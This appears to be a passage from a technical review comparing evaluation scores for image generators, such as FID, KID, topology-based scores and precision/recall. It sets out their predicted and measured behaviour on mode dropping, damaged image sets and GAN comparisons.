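With a finite sample, the topology-based scores do depend on proportions, because images in a mode are farther apart when there are fewer of them. Suppose 500 images are split equally between two modes in the real data and 450/50 in the generated data. If each mode is two-dimensional, links in the rare mode are about 2.2 times as long as in the real data, and links in the common mode are a quarter shorter. If all links within the real modes are one unit long, the Topology Distance is about 10, compared with about 22 for complete collapse. With 20-dimensional modes, typical distances change much less with the number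 of images, and the Topology Distance is only about 0.8. The same error in proportions can therefore look serious in one dataset and negligible in another.

Loops are less sensitive to uneven sampling. For points on a ring, Adamaszek and Adams show that the loop appears when the scale exceeds the largest gap between neighbouring points. With 1,000 random points and distances measured around the ring, the largest gap averages 0.75% of the circumference. If one half of the ring receives only 100 of the points, the largest gap rises to about 2.6%. In both cases the loop lasts until the scale reaches about 33% of the circumference, so its bar shortens by only about 6%. If that half receives no points, there is no loop.

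The default Geometry Score depends on proportions for another reason, which is that it uses only 64 landmarks. A mode with 1% of the images receives no landmark in about 53% of random draws. IMD should hardly change when proportions change, because its neighbour graph ignores distances. MTop-Div rises somewhat when generated images become sparser, because real images are then farther from their nearest generated neighbours.

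Precision, recall, density and coverage all use nearest-neighbour balls, but they respond differently when a generator produces fewer images in a mode. Recall stays almost constant because the balls around the generated images grow as the mode becomes sparser. It can even become misleading just before the mode vanishes. With k = 3, if only three generated images remain in a mode, the third-nearest generated neighbour of each is in another mode, so their balls stretch across the gap and may contain many real images that the generator doesn't cover.

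Coverage responds to how generated images are divided among modes, even in very large samples. A ball around a real image is less likely to contain a generated image where generated images are relatively rare. If the local ratio of generated to real images is q, the probability that a ball contains none is 1/(1 + q)ᵏ. Suppose the real images are split equally between two modes and the generated images are split 90/10. Then q is 1.8 in one mode and 0.2 in the other, and with k = 5, coverage is about 80%, compared with 97% for a balanced generator. Despite its name, coverage therefore depends on mode proportions as well as support. Density is not sensitive to these proportions, because a generated image lies in k real balls on average in either mode.

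### Copies of the training set

If a generator returns each training image exactly once and the reference set is the training set, the two sets of features are identical. FID and Topology Distance are then zero, as are Geometry Score and IMD apart from random variation in their estimates. The cross-barcode is empty, and precision and recall are both 1. KID is zero or slightly negative because its estimator excludes each image's similarity to itself within a set but includes its similarity to its copy in the other set.

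A generator that copies the reference images can get a better (lower) FID than new real photographs. Bińkowski and colleagues measured an FID of 2.25 between real test images of faces and other real images, though most of that score is probably sampling bias. Exact copies of the reference images would score 0.

Using held-out images as the reference removes this advantage but doesn't expose the copying. The training and held-out images come from the same distribution, so the copies score about as well as any other real images. The usual check, which compares scores against both sets, may also miss a generator that copies only a few images. The section on human ratings describes measured failures to detect memorisation.

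### Predictions for each score

The table lists predictions from the formulas, not experimental results. "Missed" means the score stays at or near its best value. The table assumes the usual settings, in which Geometry Score and MTop-Div use pixels and the other scores use features. The circle, shifts and reflections are in the pixel or feature space that each score uses. For MTop-Div, P is the set of real images.

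| Predicted result | FID and KID | Geometry Score | Topology Distance | IMD | MTop-Div | Precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alternate modes on a circle dropped** | Missed | Uncertain at default settings | Detected | Weak | Weak if modes are compact | Detected by recall |
| **Whole cloud shifted** | Detected | Missed | Missed | Missed | Detected, then levels off | Detected if the shift is large |
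| **Skewed cloud reflected through its mean** | Missed by FID, detected by KID | Missed | Missed | Missed | Usually detected | Usually detected |
| **All modes present in wrong proportions** | Usually detected | Only through sampling | Only through sampling | Weak or missed | Only through sampling | Missed |
| **Training set copied** | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| **Differences the encoder discards** | Missed | Possibly detected | Missed | Missed | Possibly detected | Missed |

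### What the encoder discards

The last row applies to every score computed from features. Bińkowski and colleagues point out that KID is equivalent to an MMD on the images themselves, with the kernel k(φ(x), φ(y)), where φ(x) denotes the features of an image x. A better kernel, a larger sample or a full barcode can't recover information that φ discards.

Inception-v3's standard input is a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers, from which FID keeps 2,048 features. Any continuous function from the larger space to the smaller one necessarily gives some different images the same features. Larger images lose detail before they reach the network. Shrinking a photograph from 1,024 to 299 pixels across merges about 3.4 pixels into one in each direction, so a generator's errors in very fine texture may disappear.

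Information lost in the features can also hide whole kinds of image. Tsitsulin and colleagues found that the large-scale heat trace of CIFAR-100 was close to that of CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes. They traced this to Inception features that don't separate the CIFAR-100 classes well. If two classes overlap completely in feature space, persistent homology can't reveal that a generator has dropped one of them. Replacing FID with Topology Distance on the same features wouldn't help, but using a different encoder might.

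## Tests on artificial point clouds

Artificial point clouds test these predictions most cleanly, because the researcher chooses both distributions and knows exactly how they differ. But a score's inventors usually choose the clouds used to test it, and their choice often determines which score performs best.

### Clouds with the same mean and covariance

Horak and colleagues compared a single Gaussian with a mixture of two Gaussians that has the same mean and variance. They drew five sets of 600 points from each distribution and computed the scores between sets. FID and KID did not distinguish the two distributions. Topology Distance separated them clearly, and Geometry Score separated them less well. The paper shows these results as heat maps without printed values.

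FID had to fail here. KID's failure suggests that the mixture was symmetric, with two equal modes, so that the third-order averages matched too. KID would have detected a lopsided mixture. For example, suppose a single feature has 90% of its points around 0.3 and 10% around −2.7, with a variance of 0.19 in each mode. The overall mean is 0 and the variance is 1, so the FID from a standard Gaussian is zero, but the KID is about 3.8.

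The test also suited Topology Distance better than Geometry Score. Neither distribution has a loop, so Geometry Score could measure only loops formed by chance among the sampled points. Even the success of Topology Distance is hard to interpret, because only one of the 599 links in the mixture's tree has to bridge the two modes. The others may be shorter than in the single Gaussian because each mode is tighter, so the score may mainly reflect the spacing of points within the modes.

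*The Fault in Our Metrics* shows that FID also can't separate a standard Gaussian from a uniform distribution on a cube with every coordinate between −√3 and √3. Their means and covariances agree in any number of dimensions. Their third moments are also equal, so KID is zero too. They first differ in the average of x⁴, which is 3 for the Gaussian and 1.8 for the cube. Topology-based scores have no obvious way to separate them either, since both distributions are solid, without loops or gaps.

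The same paper's main counterexample has eleven points. The real set is the five corners of a regular pentagon, each at distance 1 from the centre. The generated set has one point at the centre and five at the corners of a second pentagon, which is 1.118 times as large and rotated by 36 degrees. The Fréchet distance is 0, and with k = 1, precision, recall and coverage are all 1, although the two sets share no points.

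The paper doesn't compute topology-based scores for the pentagons, but they can be worked out from the formulas. The real pentagon has a loop from scale 1.18 to 1.90, while the central point of the generated set prevents a loop. A Geometry Score based on the complete barcodes, over scales from 0 to 2, would be about 0.26. MTop-Div, however, is zero in both directions, although the H0 bars do show the difference between the sets. No loop can last because each real corner is 0.66 from each of two generated corners, as with the missing modes on the circle.

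Precision and recall fail on the pentagons because the sets are so small. If each point were a dense cluster of images, the balls would shrink to fit inside the clusters, and both scores would fall to zero. The Fréchet distance would stay close to zero however many images there were.

### The Chamfer distance

*The Fault in Our Metrics* uses the pentagons to argue for its own Chamfer-based score, which averages the distances from each point to its K nearest neighbours in the other set. Lower values are better for both fidelity and coverage. With K = 1, the pentagons have a fidelity of 0.72 and a coverage of 0.66. If every other mode is missing from the circle and the modes are very tight, fidelity is close to 0 and coverage is about 0.38r, so the scores correctly indicate a diversity problem.

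The score depends less on K than precision does. In a test with 10,000 images from a one-step generator, raising K from 1 to 3 increased precision from 0.52 to 0.78, but Chamfer fidelity rose only from 10.50 to 11.04. With 100,000 images in each set and the features already available, the score took 4.2 seconds to compute on one graphics processor, compared with 26 seconds for FID and 52 for precision and recall.

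As with MTop-Div, even a perfect generator would score above zero. Coverage also improves when a generator simply produces more images. The paper presents this as an advantage, but it means generators need equal sample sizes for a fair comparison.

### Loops and shifted rings

Khrulkov and Oseledets tested whether Geometry Score can count loops in five planar sets of 5,000 points each, with a noisy circle as the reference. In every set, the loop count with the longest average living time was correct, with almost 100% confidence. The score also identified which of the other four sets was most like the circle. In a separate test, the algorithm correctly found no loops in points from a flat 32-dimensional region of a 784-dimensional space, the same dimension as MNIST images. Khrulkov and Oseledets warn that the answers are less certain for more complicated data.

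The planar test used a maximum slack 16 times the default for 5,000 points, or about 0.25 for a circle of radius 1. This is enough for a continuous ring but less than the squared gap of 0.59 between eight tight modes. Geometry Score's success on the noisy circle therefore doesn't contradict the prediction that it can miss a loop formed by separate modes.

Barannikov and colleagues moved two rings of 1,000 points apart. Geometry Score did not change, as expected from its formula, while MTop-Div and the length of the longest H0 bar did. They compared MTop-Div only with Geometry Score in this test. FID, computed directly on the points, would also have changed. The experiment shows an advantage over an earlier topology-based score, but not over FID.

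Another test used two generators trained on a mixture of five Gaussians. The original GAN captured all five modes, while WGAN-GP, a later design with a different training objective, covered only two, and those poorly. Geometry Score gave the same distribution of loop counts for both clouds, but MTop-Div distinguished them. This isn't strong evidence against the prediction that MTop-Div responds weakly to compact missing modes, because it may have responded to WGAN-GP's errors within the modes it did cover. FID would probably have detected the failure too, since losing three of five modes usually moves the mean.

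### Seven modes in 64 dimensions

*TopP&R* has the most informative toy test of mode dropping, with 10,000 real and 10,000 generated points from seven Gaussian modes in 64 dimensions. The experiment gradually moves generated points from six modes into the seventh. One version empties the six modes one after another, and the other thins them all at once. Every generated point still belongs to a real mode, so fidelity should stay at 1.

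When the modes disappeared one by one, TopP correctly stayed at 1, while precision was mostly below 1 and density fluctuated above it. When all six modes shrank together, recall did not respond. Neither did Geometric Component Analysis (GCA), another topology-based score, which links nearby real and generated points and computes precision and recall from the resulting clusters. Coverage fell slowly, and TopR followed the reference line most closely.

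*CADMA* (2026) repeats the seven-mode test with newer scores. Its reference line falls linearly from 1 to 1/7 as points move from six of the modes into the seventh. Several existing scores still gave high recall after most of the points had left the six modes. Among the existing scores, Clipped Coverage came closest to the line. The paper's own method also reports separate values for mode dropping and mode collapse, and the collapse value rises as points crowd into the remaining mode.

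The line measures the share of real images that could each be paired with a different generated image from the same mode. That is a sensible definition of diversity, but recall uses a different one. The table compares the two definitions when all six modes shrink together. The coverage column comes from the formula for uneven proportions, with k = 5.

| Points left in each of the six modes | Reference line | Ideal recall | Predicted coverage |
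|---|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| **50%** | 57% | 100% | 89% |
| **20%** | 31% | 100% | 66% |
| **10%** | 23% | 100% | 47% |
| **None** | 14% | 14% | 14% |

The results therefore confirm the predictions for both recall and coverage. TopR is harder to explain because it converges to ideal recall, so with a large enough sample it should stay near 100% until the modes are empty. It probably fits the line closely here because thinned modes fall below its noise threshold. This makes TopR useful for detecting rare modes with 10,000 images, but the fit should disappear as the sample grows.

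### Outliers and swapped points

*TopP&R* also tests the metrics on two Gaussian clouds in 64 dimensions, moving the generated cloud past the real one. Both sets have outliers at the point whose coordinates are all 3, which is 24 units from the centre of the real cloud, so the nearest-neighbour ball around an outlier is very large. When the generated cloud moves towards the outliers, it enters the ball around the real outlier, and density wrongly indicates high fidelity. When the generated cloud moves away, the ball around the generated outlier grows until it contains the real cloud, and recall wrongly indicates high diversity. TopP&R was unaffected by the outliers. GCA hardly detected the movement, even after an exhaustive search for better settings.

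In a further test, the centres were 8 units apart and up to 15% of both sets was corrupted, either by replacing points with uniform noise or by swapping real points with generated ones. The paper takes zero as the correct value for both fidelity and diversity. TopP&R stayed relatively stable up to 15% corruption, while precision, recall, density and coverage changed more. Removing outliers beforehand with two standard methods did not stabilise those four scores. The paper's theorem covers a corrupted share of only about 1/√n, or 1% for 10,000 points, so the evidence for stability at 15% is experimental.

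It is debatable whether zero is the right score after swapping. If 1,500 of 10,000 generated points lie in the real cloud, a user could reasonably say that 15% of the output is realistic, but a score that stays at zero treats those points as noise.

### What changes in high dimensions

Räisä and colleagues collected toy tests from earlier papers, added some of their own, and applied them to six pairs of fidelity and diversity scores. They were not proposing a new score, and they used a program to check the results against fixed success criteria, so their evaluation was more independent than those in papers that introduce a score. Every score failed many of the tests. They left out TopP&R because it was too slow, although *TopP&R* reports a time of about two minutes for 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images. The discrepancy may come from the software or settings.

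One test shows that a picture in the plane can be misleading. The real and generated points lie on two spheres with the same centre but different radii, so the sets don't overlap and both fidelity and diversity should be low. In high dimensions, many scores are correct when the generated sphere is larger but not when it is smaller, or the reverse. Suppose the real sphere has radius 1 and the generated one 0.8. Two real points are typically about 1.41 apart, but a real and a generated point are only about 1.28 apart. The generated points therefore tend to fall inside the balls around real points, and precision is high even though no generated point lies on the real sphere.

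Gaussian clouds cause a similar problem. *GICDM* (2026), which proposes a correction for scores based on nearest neighbours, points out that a high-dimensional Gaussian resembles a hollow sphere. In 64 dimensions, the points of a standard Gaussian lie about 8 units from the centre, with a standard deviation of 0.7. A generator with half the spread in every direction puts its points about 4 units from the centre, where there are almost no real points. In two dimensions, this generator would have high fidelity and low diversity, but in 64 dimensions its fidelity is arguably low as well. *GICDM* therefore changes the criteria for success in this test when it repeats the checks by Räisä and colleagues.

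Loops also tend to persist over a narrower range of scales in high dimensions than in planar examples. With 2,048 independent features of variance 1, the distance between two points is about 64, with a standard deviation of 1. Almost all the edges of a Vietoris–Rips complex then appear within a narrow range of scales, so any loop fills soon after it forms. Real image features are correlated, which lowers their effective dimension, so they probably fall between this extreme and the rings in the plane.

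## Tests on real image sets damaged in known ways

A test on real photographs keeps the complicated structure of image data but can still have a known answer. The researcher splits a collection of images into two sets, keeps one unchanged as the reference, and damages the other in controlled steps, for example by removing one class of object, then two, then three. The damaged set stands in for a generator's output, and a good score should get worse at every step.

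Removing a whole class creates a cruder fault than real generators have. A face generator might produce no elderly people in hats but still produce many elderly people and many hats, and it would probably have other faults too. In these tests the remaining images are real photographs, so no other faults mask the missing class. Removing images by class also favours scores computed on Inception features, because Inception was trained to tell classes of object apart. A score that detects a missing class may still overlook a missing pose or hairstyle.

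### Missing and added classes

Barannikov and colleagues tested MTop-Div on CIFAR-10 with five kinds of damage: removing classes, adding classes, removing variants within classes, erasing a random rectangle from each image, and adding Gaussian noise. The test set was the reference, and an equally large sample of training images stood in for the generator's output. They computed both MTop-Div(D, M) and Geometry Score on pixels.

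Kendall's rank correlation was used to summarise the results. It is the share of pairs of damage levels that a score puts in the right order, minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Averaged over the five kinds of damage, it was 0.89 for MTop-Div and 0.36 for Geometry Score. If there were no ties, MTop-Div ordered just under 95% of the pairs correctly and Geometry Score 68%. Geometry Score rose steadily only for added classes and removed variants, so it failed on dropped classes.

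Barannikov and colleagues state that FID also performed well, but they left it off the plot for readability and give no correlation for it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that MTop-Div improves on Geometry Score, but not that it improves on FID.

A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the change. The formula suggests that MTop-Div rises only slightly when compact modes are missing, but a small, steady rise would still give a correlation of 1. CIFAR-10 classes are probably far from compact in pixel space anyway, since a white plane against a blue sky may be closer to a white bird against a blue sky than to another plane.

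*Assessing Image and Text Generation with Topological Analysis and Fuzzy Logic*, by Mordido, Niedermeier and Meinel, introduced the FTI score and also tested how FID responds to missing classes. They used half of a dataset's classes as the real set. The simulated output started with the same classes, and they replaced one with an unseen class at each step until the two sets had no class in common. FID rose almost linearly on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it stalled after three of the five classes had been replaced.

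The swapping may explain the stall. If the classes followed CIFAR-10's usual order, the real set contained planes, cars, birds, cats and deer, two kinds of vehicle and three of animal. After three swaps, the simulated output contained only animals. The last two swaps brought in ships and trucks, which restored the original balance. The mean of the features could then have moved partly back towards the real mean, even as the last shared classes disappeared. Recall from nearest-neighbour balls also rose on CIFAR-10 when no real class was left, which fits this explanation. Because every step replaced a real class with a new one, the test can't show how FID responds to dropping classes alone.

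In another test, Mordido and colleagues only added classes. The simulated output began with one real class, gained the other real ones, and then gained invented classes that were absent from the real set. FID responded to the missing real classes, but on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it hardly changed when they added the invented ones. This may be partly because FID squares the distance between the real and simulated means. Adding five invented classes to five real ones moves the simulated mean only half as far as replacing the real ones would, so the mean's contribution to FID is only a quarter as large. FTI behaved as intended on all three datasets.

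This seems to conflict with Barannikov and colleagues' statement that FID did well on a benchmark that included added classes. Both could be right, because a rise that is barely visible on a plot can still be steady.

*What FID Hides* (August 2026) tested dropping classes on its own, and FID performed best. The paper turns each score into a statistical test. It computes the score between a reference set of 200 real images and another 200 with some classes missing, then shuffles the images between the two sets 499 times and recomputes the score each time. A difference counts as detected if the original score is among the most extreme 5%. The *power* of a score is the share of 300 repetitions in which it detects the difference, so a useless score would have a power of about 0.05. The table gives the results for Inception features, reduced to 128 numbers per image. ZID is the paper's own score,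 explained below.

| Score | CIFAR-10, 2 of 10 classes missing | Tiny-ImageNet, 100 of 200 classes missing |
|---|---|---|
| **FID** | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| **KID** | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| **Coverage** | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| **ZID** | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| **MIND** | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| **Recall** | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| **Density** | 0.06 | 0.05 |

FID's lead is more convincing because it comes from a paper that argues against relying on FID. The result also makes sense, because removing classes nearly always shifts the feature mean. Density measures fidelity, so it should not respond to missing classes. Coverage probably did worse on Tiny-ImageNet because 200 images from 200 classes is only about one per class. An image's nearest neighbours then mostly come from other classes, whether or not its own class is missing. The paper tested no score based on persistent homology, so these figures don't show whether MTop-Div or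 Topology Distance would have beaten FID.

*TopP&R* covers a harder case, in which nine of ten classes from Baby ImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet, shrink together while the total number of images stays fixed. The TopP&R metric responded even to small changes, which precision and recall, and density and coverage, detected poorly. As in the paper's test with artificial modes, success meant a diversity score that fell linearly, which even ideal recall would not do. The paper doesn't discuss FID in this test.

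### Noise, blur and rearranged faces

FID is usually good at grading the strength of a single kind of image damage, though comparing different kinds is harder. Mordido and colleagues found that FID increased tenfold on almost imperceptible noise, and *TopP&R* lists the ability to grade distortion among FID's advantages.

Liu and colleagues damaged 10,000 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, in three ways. They added noise by changing each pixel's brightness at random by up to 33 levels out of 255, masked 7 of 64 squares with a colour taken from the face, or rearranged the image by twice swapping randomly chosen squares in a grid of 16. They describe the noisy faces as good, the masked ones as bad and the rearranged ones as worst, and call this the human judgement, but report no study with raters. They then computed the Fréchet distance with three encoders: Inception,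 an *autoencoder* (a network that learns to compress and rebuild images) trained on the faces, and the discriminator of a GAN.

| Encoder | Pixel noise | Masked patches | Swapped patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inception (standard FID)** | 76 | 74 | 71 |
| **Autoencoder** | 83 | 21,417 | 38,609 |
| **GAN discriminator** | 122,466 | 48,322 | 28,557 |

Standard FID ranked the three sets in the reverse of the assumed human order. The same formula matched that order when it used the autoencoder's features, so Liu and colleagues attribute the reversal to Inception's features, which were learned for recognising objects in general rather than the details of faces.

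Horak and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten groups of 500 faces and kept the Inception features. FID and KID again fell from noise to masking to swapping, while Topology Distance rose. Since all three scores used the same features, the researchers attributed the difference to topology. Changing either the encoder or the statistic therefore fixes the problem here.

Topology Distance may have succeeded partly because it is insensitive to some kinds of damage. Noise gives every photograph a similar grainy texture, which could push all the features in roughly the same direction. FID includes the full size of this shift, but Topology Distance is unaffected by it. If this happened, Topology Distance gave the noisy faces a good score because it didn't measure most of the damage.

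The experiment is also small, with only three conditions, each at one strength. A random ordering would match the human order one time in six. Stronger noise might have changed the human order too. FID's values differ by only about 5 points in 76, so a fairer reading is that FID scored the three kinds of damage as about equally bad.

Horak and colleagues ran a broader test on CIFAR-100-C, a published collection of photographs with 16 kinds of damage, each at five strengths. They used 5,000 images in ten groups. For many kinds of damage, including Gaussian noise, frost and elastic distortion, Topology Distance rose with strength more consistently than Geometry Score. But Topology Distance used Inception features while Geometry Score used pixels, and Horak and colleagues take the result as evidence for using features over pixels. They didn't include FID, so the test doesn't show whether topology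 adds anything when the features are the same.

Tsitsulin and colleagues blurred the CIFAR-10 training images by increasing amounts and compared them with the originals, averaging over 100 samples of 10,000 images. They scaled FID, KID and IMD so that each gave a distance of 1 between CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. When the Gaussian blur had a standard deviation of one pixel, the blurred images were already farther from the originals by FID and KID than CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs, was. By IMD, this happened only at two pixels. With more blur, the FID and KID distances reached 1, the same as for MNIST.

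IMD's tolerance of blur looks like a weakness for grading image quality, although it was presented as robustness. A one-pixel blur is large for CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 pixels wide. The equivalent on a photograph 1,024 pixels wide would be 32 pixels. A user who wants sharp images needs a score that reacts strongly to this. IMD reacts little because its graph records only which images are neighbours, and blur can bring all the images closer together without changing that.

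The tolerance is useful for checking whether a generator covers the right kinds of image in the right relation to one another, regardless of sharpness. FID can't measure this when blur dominates the score. It put a heavily blurred photograph of a horse and a handwritten 7 about equally far from the original photographs, even though the blurred photograph still has much more in common with a horse.

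Reports disagree on how well MTop-Div tracks image damage. Barannikov and colleagues found that it rose almost steadily with noise and erased rectangles. *TopP&R* applied Gaussian noise, blur, black rectangles and salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) to FFHQ, a collection of high-resolution face photographs, and found MTop-Div inconsistent, while a combination of TopP and TopR followed the strength of the damage. Each paper's results favoured its own score, but Barannikov and colleagues also used MTop-Div on pixels, while *TopP&R* used it on encoder features.

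Given its formula, MTop-Div could plausibly be inconsistent on features. The score levels off once strong damage has moved all the damaged images' features away from those of the real images. If the damage also makes their features more alike, as a large black rectangle might, the loops among them shrink and the score can fall. The pixel result and the feature result could therefore both be correct.

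MTop-Div has a clear advantage over Geometry Score when the damage rearranges the pixels of every image in the same way. Barannikov and colleagues flipped the fives in MNIST vertically, which makes them look more like twos, and compared them with the original fives. Geometry Score was 0.0, the value for identical sets, while MTop-Div was 6,154. Geometry Score cannot detect this flip or any other fixed rearrangement of the pixels. The paper reports no FID for this test, but FID would probably have changed too, since an encoder is unlikely to give a five and a flipped five the same features.

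### Telling collapse from too much variety

FID is never negative, so it can't show whether a generator's images are too similar or too varied. *What FID Hides* proposes ZID (Z-resolved Integrated Diagnostic) partly to recover this information. It starts from the similarities within each set. For m real and n generated images, let U_real be the total similarity over all pairs of real images and U_gen the total over all pairs of generated images. ZID uses two combinations of them:

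W = U_real / (m − 1) + U_gen / (n − 1)

D = U_real − U_gen

The test compares W and D with their values after the images are randomly shuffled between the sets. If the generated cloud has shifted away from the real one, images tend to be more similar within each set than after shuffling, so W is high. D is negative if the generated images are too much alike, because U_gen is then too high relative to U_real, and positive if they are too spread out.

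ZID calculates W and D with three measures of similarity, which are a nearest-neighbour graph weighted by rank, a Gaussian kernel with a typical bandwidth, and one with a narrow bandwidth. It expresses each result as a number of standard deviations from its average under shuffling. For each of the six numbers, r is the probability that a Gaussian variable would be at least that far from its average. With these probabilities sorted from smallest to largest, the score is

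ZID = −log of the smallest value of 6rᵢ / i, for i from 1 to 6

with that value capped at 1. If one number is 4 standard deviations from its average and the other five are close to theirs, the score is about 7.9. If all six are 4 standard deviations away, it is 9.7. One strong signal is therefore almost enough for a high score. The direction comes separately from the three D values, and the method gives no direction if the clear signals among them have opposite signs.

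To test the direction, the paper took Inception features of 2,500 real images and multiplied each one's distance from their mean by a factor c. The sign was correct for both contraction (c < 1) and expansion (c > 1). FID was nearly the same at c = 0.8 as at c = 1.1, and slightly better for a mild contraction (19.43 at c = 0.9) than for no damage (19.50 at c = 1).

This preference for mild collapse comes from sampling bias. If T is the total variance of the real features, the Fréchet formula gives approximately

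FID(c) = (1 − c)²T + c × FID(1)

The first term is the true distance, which grows as the cloud contracts. The second is the bias from having too few images, which is proportional to c. The two published values imply that T is about 190. The formula then gives an FID of about 23 at both c = 0.8 and c = 1.1, which matches the paper's observation that the two are nearly equal. A corrected estimate such as FID∞ or VALE should remove most of the false preference for collapse, but it still wouldn't show whether the cloud had contracted or expanded.

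The problem is much worse with only 200 images. The paper damaged the features of CIFAR-10 images in eight ways, each at a mild and a severe level, and counted how often a score was at least as bad for the severe damage as for the mild damage, where guessing would give 50%.

| Damage to the features | FID | KID | ZID |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shift in one direction** | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| **Contraction towards the mean** | 27% | 64% | 100% |
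| **Changed linear correlations** | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Nonlinear dependence between features** | 45% | 61% | 92% |
| **Changed skewness** | 50% | 61% | 100% |
| **Changed kurtosis (how heavy the tails are)** | 52% | 48% | 100% |
| **Two modes with the original mean and covariance** | 55% | 59% | 83% |
| **Noise where real features hardly vary** | 100% | 100% | 100% |

FID could not detect the nonlinear dependence, skewness, kurtosis or two modes, because the paper restored the original mean and covariance after each of these changes. The results confirm the known fact that FID compares only means and covariances, but they don't show how often generators make such errors. The paper also changed the features rather than the pixels, so there may be no images with exactly these features.

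Contraction of the whole cloud is only a rough model of intra-mode collapse. *What FID Hides* also tested a closer model by replacing up to half of a sample with slightly altered copies of other members, then restoring the mean and covariance. FID did not track the share of copies, with a rank correlation between −0.10 and 0.06, depending on how much the copies were altered. For ZID the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.97, mainly because its narrow kernel responds to pairs of images that are unusually close.

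Topology Distance should also detect such copies, because they shorten the links in the minimum spanning tree, but nobody seems to have run this comparison. The nearest equivalent in the paper is GET, an older statistical test that builds minimum spanning trees on the real and generated images together. It detected many of the eight kinds of damage but was weak on shifts, nonlinear dependence and the two modes.

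### Sets built to match the mean and covariance

Liu and colleagues altered the features of the MNIST test images while keeping their mean and covariance the same, so the FID between the original and altered features was 0. They found the two directions in which the features varied most, rescaled both to the same variance, swapped each image's coordinates along them, and undid the scaling. Their own score, which averages the Fréchet distances computed separately for each digit, rose from 0 to 540. If the two directions had equal variance to begin with, the swap would be a reflection of the feature cloud, and Topology Distance on the same features would also be 0.

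They then built images whose features approximated the altered ones. Many of these looked like mixtures of two digits, but their FID was 72.8, slightly better than the 73.1 for digits from a partly trained GAN.

*What FID Hides* started from random noise and adjusted the pixels of 512 small images until the mean and covariance of their Inception features approached those of real ImageNet photographs. The resulting images still look like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for real photographs held back from the reference set. KID was practically zero for both, while ZID was 17.2 for the noise images and 0.86 for the photographs. With CIFAR-10 as the reference, FID was 31.1 for the noise images and 76.0 for real images.

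These comparisons make FID look worse than it is in normal use. With 512 images and 2,048 features, the real photographs' score of 58.6 is probably almost all sampling bias. The noise images avoided much of that bias because the optimisation fitted them to the same sample that FID used as its reference. The paper also reports a fairer test, which draws features independently from a two-mode distribution with the same mean and covariance as real CIFAR-10 features. With 2,000 samples, FID was 24.5 for the artificial features and 24.3 for real ones, and with 25,000 it was 2.00 and 1.99. FID no longer gave the artificial set a better score, but it didn't separate the two sets even with 25,000 samples. ZID separated them with 2,000, at 84.3 for the artificial features and 0.32 for the real ones.

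## Rankings of trained generators and tracking of training runs

Unlike with the damaged image sets, nobody knows exactly what is wrong with a trained generator, so there is no correct answer to check a score against. Researchers usually compare a new score with FID, a classifier, or their own impression of the images. If the new score agrees with FID, it probably responds to large differences in quality, but agreement can't show that it improves on FID. Only a disagreement could show that, and someone would then have to decide which score is right.

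### WGAN against WGAN-GP

Several papers compare the Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) with its variant WGAN-GP. In both, the network that judges the images estimates a Wasserstein distance between the real and generated distributions. This estimate works only if the network's output changes gradually as the image changes. WGAN enforces this by limiting the network's weights, and WGAN-GP by penalising steep changes in the output.

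Barannikov and colleagues trained both on four datasets, including SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. Lower is better for both scores.

| Dataset | MTop-Div, WGAN | MTop-Div, WGAN-GP | FID, WGAN | FID, WGAN-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | 353.1 | 1,637.4 | 154.6 | 399.2 |
| **SVHN** | 332.0 | 963.2 | 101.6 | 154.7 |
| **MNIST** | 2,042.8 | 1,526.1 | 31.8 | 22.0 |
| **Fashion-MNIST** | 919.6 | 660.4 | 52.9 | 35.1 |

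Both scores favour WGAN on the first two datasets and WGAN-GP on the other two. Two unrelated scores would agree on all four only one time in 16. The gap between the two GANs is also widest on CIFAR-10 by both scores. These figures are for MTop-Div(M, D), which rises when generated images lie away from real ones, so they mainly measure fidelity and are of little use for detecting missing modes.

Tsitsulin and colleagues made a similar comparison with IMD, KID and FID. They drew 10,000 images from each GAN, compared them with 10,000 real ones, and averaged over 100 repetitions.

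| Dataset | IMD, WGAN | IMD, WGAN-GP | KID × 1,000, WGAN | KID × 1,000, WGAN-GP | FID, WGAN | FID, WGAN-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST** | 57.74 | 10.77 | 47.26 | 5.53 | 31.75 | 8.95 |
| **Fashion-MNIST** | 118.14 | 13.45 | 119.93 | 25.49 | 152.44 | 35.31 |
| **CIFAR-10** | 18.10 | 10.84 | 93.89 | 59.59 | 101.43 | 80.65 |
| **CelebA** | 10.11 | 2.84 | 217.28 | 92.71 | 205.63 | 85.55 |

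All three scores favour WGAN-GP every time. This is a slightly easier test than the previous one, because the better GAN never changes.

On CIFAR-10, the two papers disagree: by FID, WGAN-GP is much worse than WGAN in the first table but better in the second. WGAN-GP's FID of 399 in the first table suggests that its training failed. WGAN's FID of 101.43 in the second table has a 99% confidence interval of only ±0.09, but that interval covers variation from the choice of images, not between training runs. Another group's WGAN had an FID of 154.6 on the same dataset. Each row therefore shows only that the scores agree about one pair of trained networks, not which design is better.

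FID and IMD also disagree when researchers compare scores between datasets, which they seldom do. Both GANs score worst on CelebA by FID but best on it by IMD. This may be partly because IMD tolerates blur, since a blurry face can still have the right neighbours.

Khrulkov and Oseledets also compared WGAN and WGAN-GP on MNIST. They trained both for 25 epochs (passes through the training data), generated 60,000 digits from each, and sorted them with a classifier to compute a separate Geometry Score for each digit. WGAN-GP scored better on almost every digit, although both GANs came very close to the real distribution of loop counts. WGAN-GP thus does better than WGAN on MNIST by three topology-based or related scores in three papers, and by FID in the two papers that include it.

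### Truncated StyleGAN images

StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 are later GANs that can use *truncation*, which means moving the generator's internal code towards the average code before drawing an image. At a truncation level of 0.7, the code keeps 70% of its distance from the average, and at 1.0 it doesn't move. Lower levels give better images on average, but less variety.

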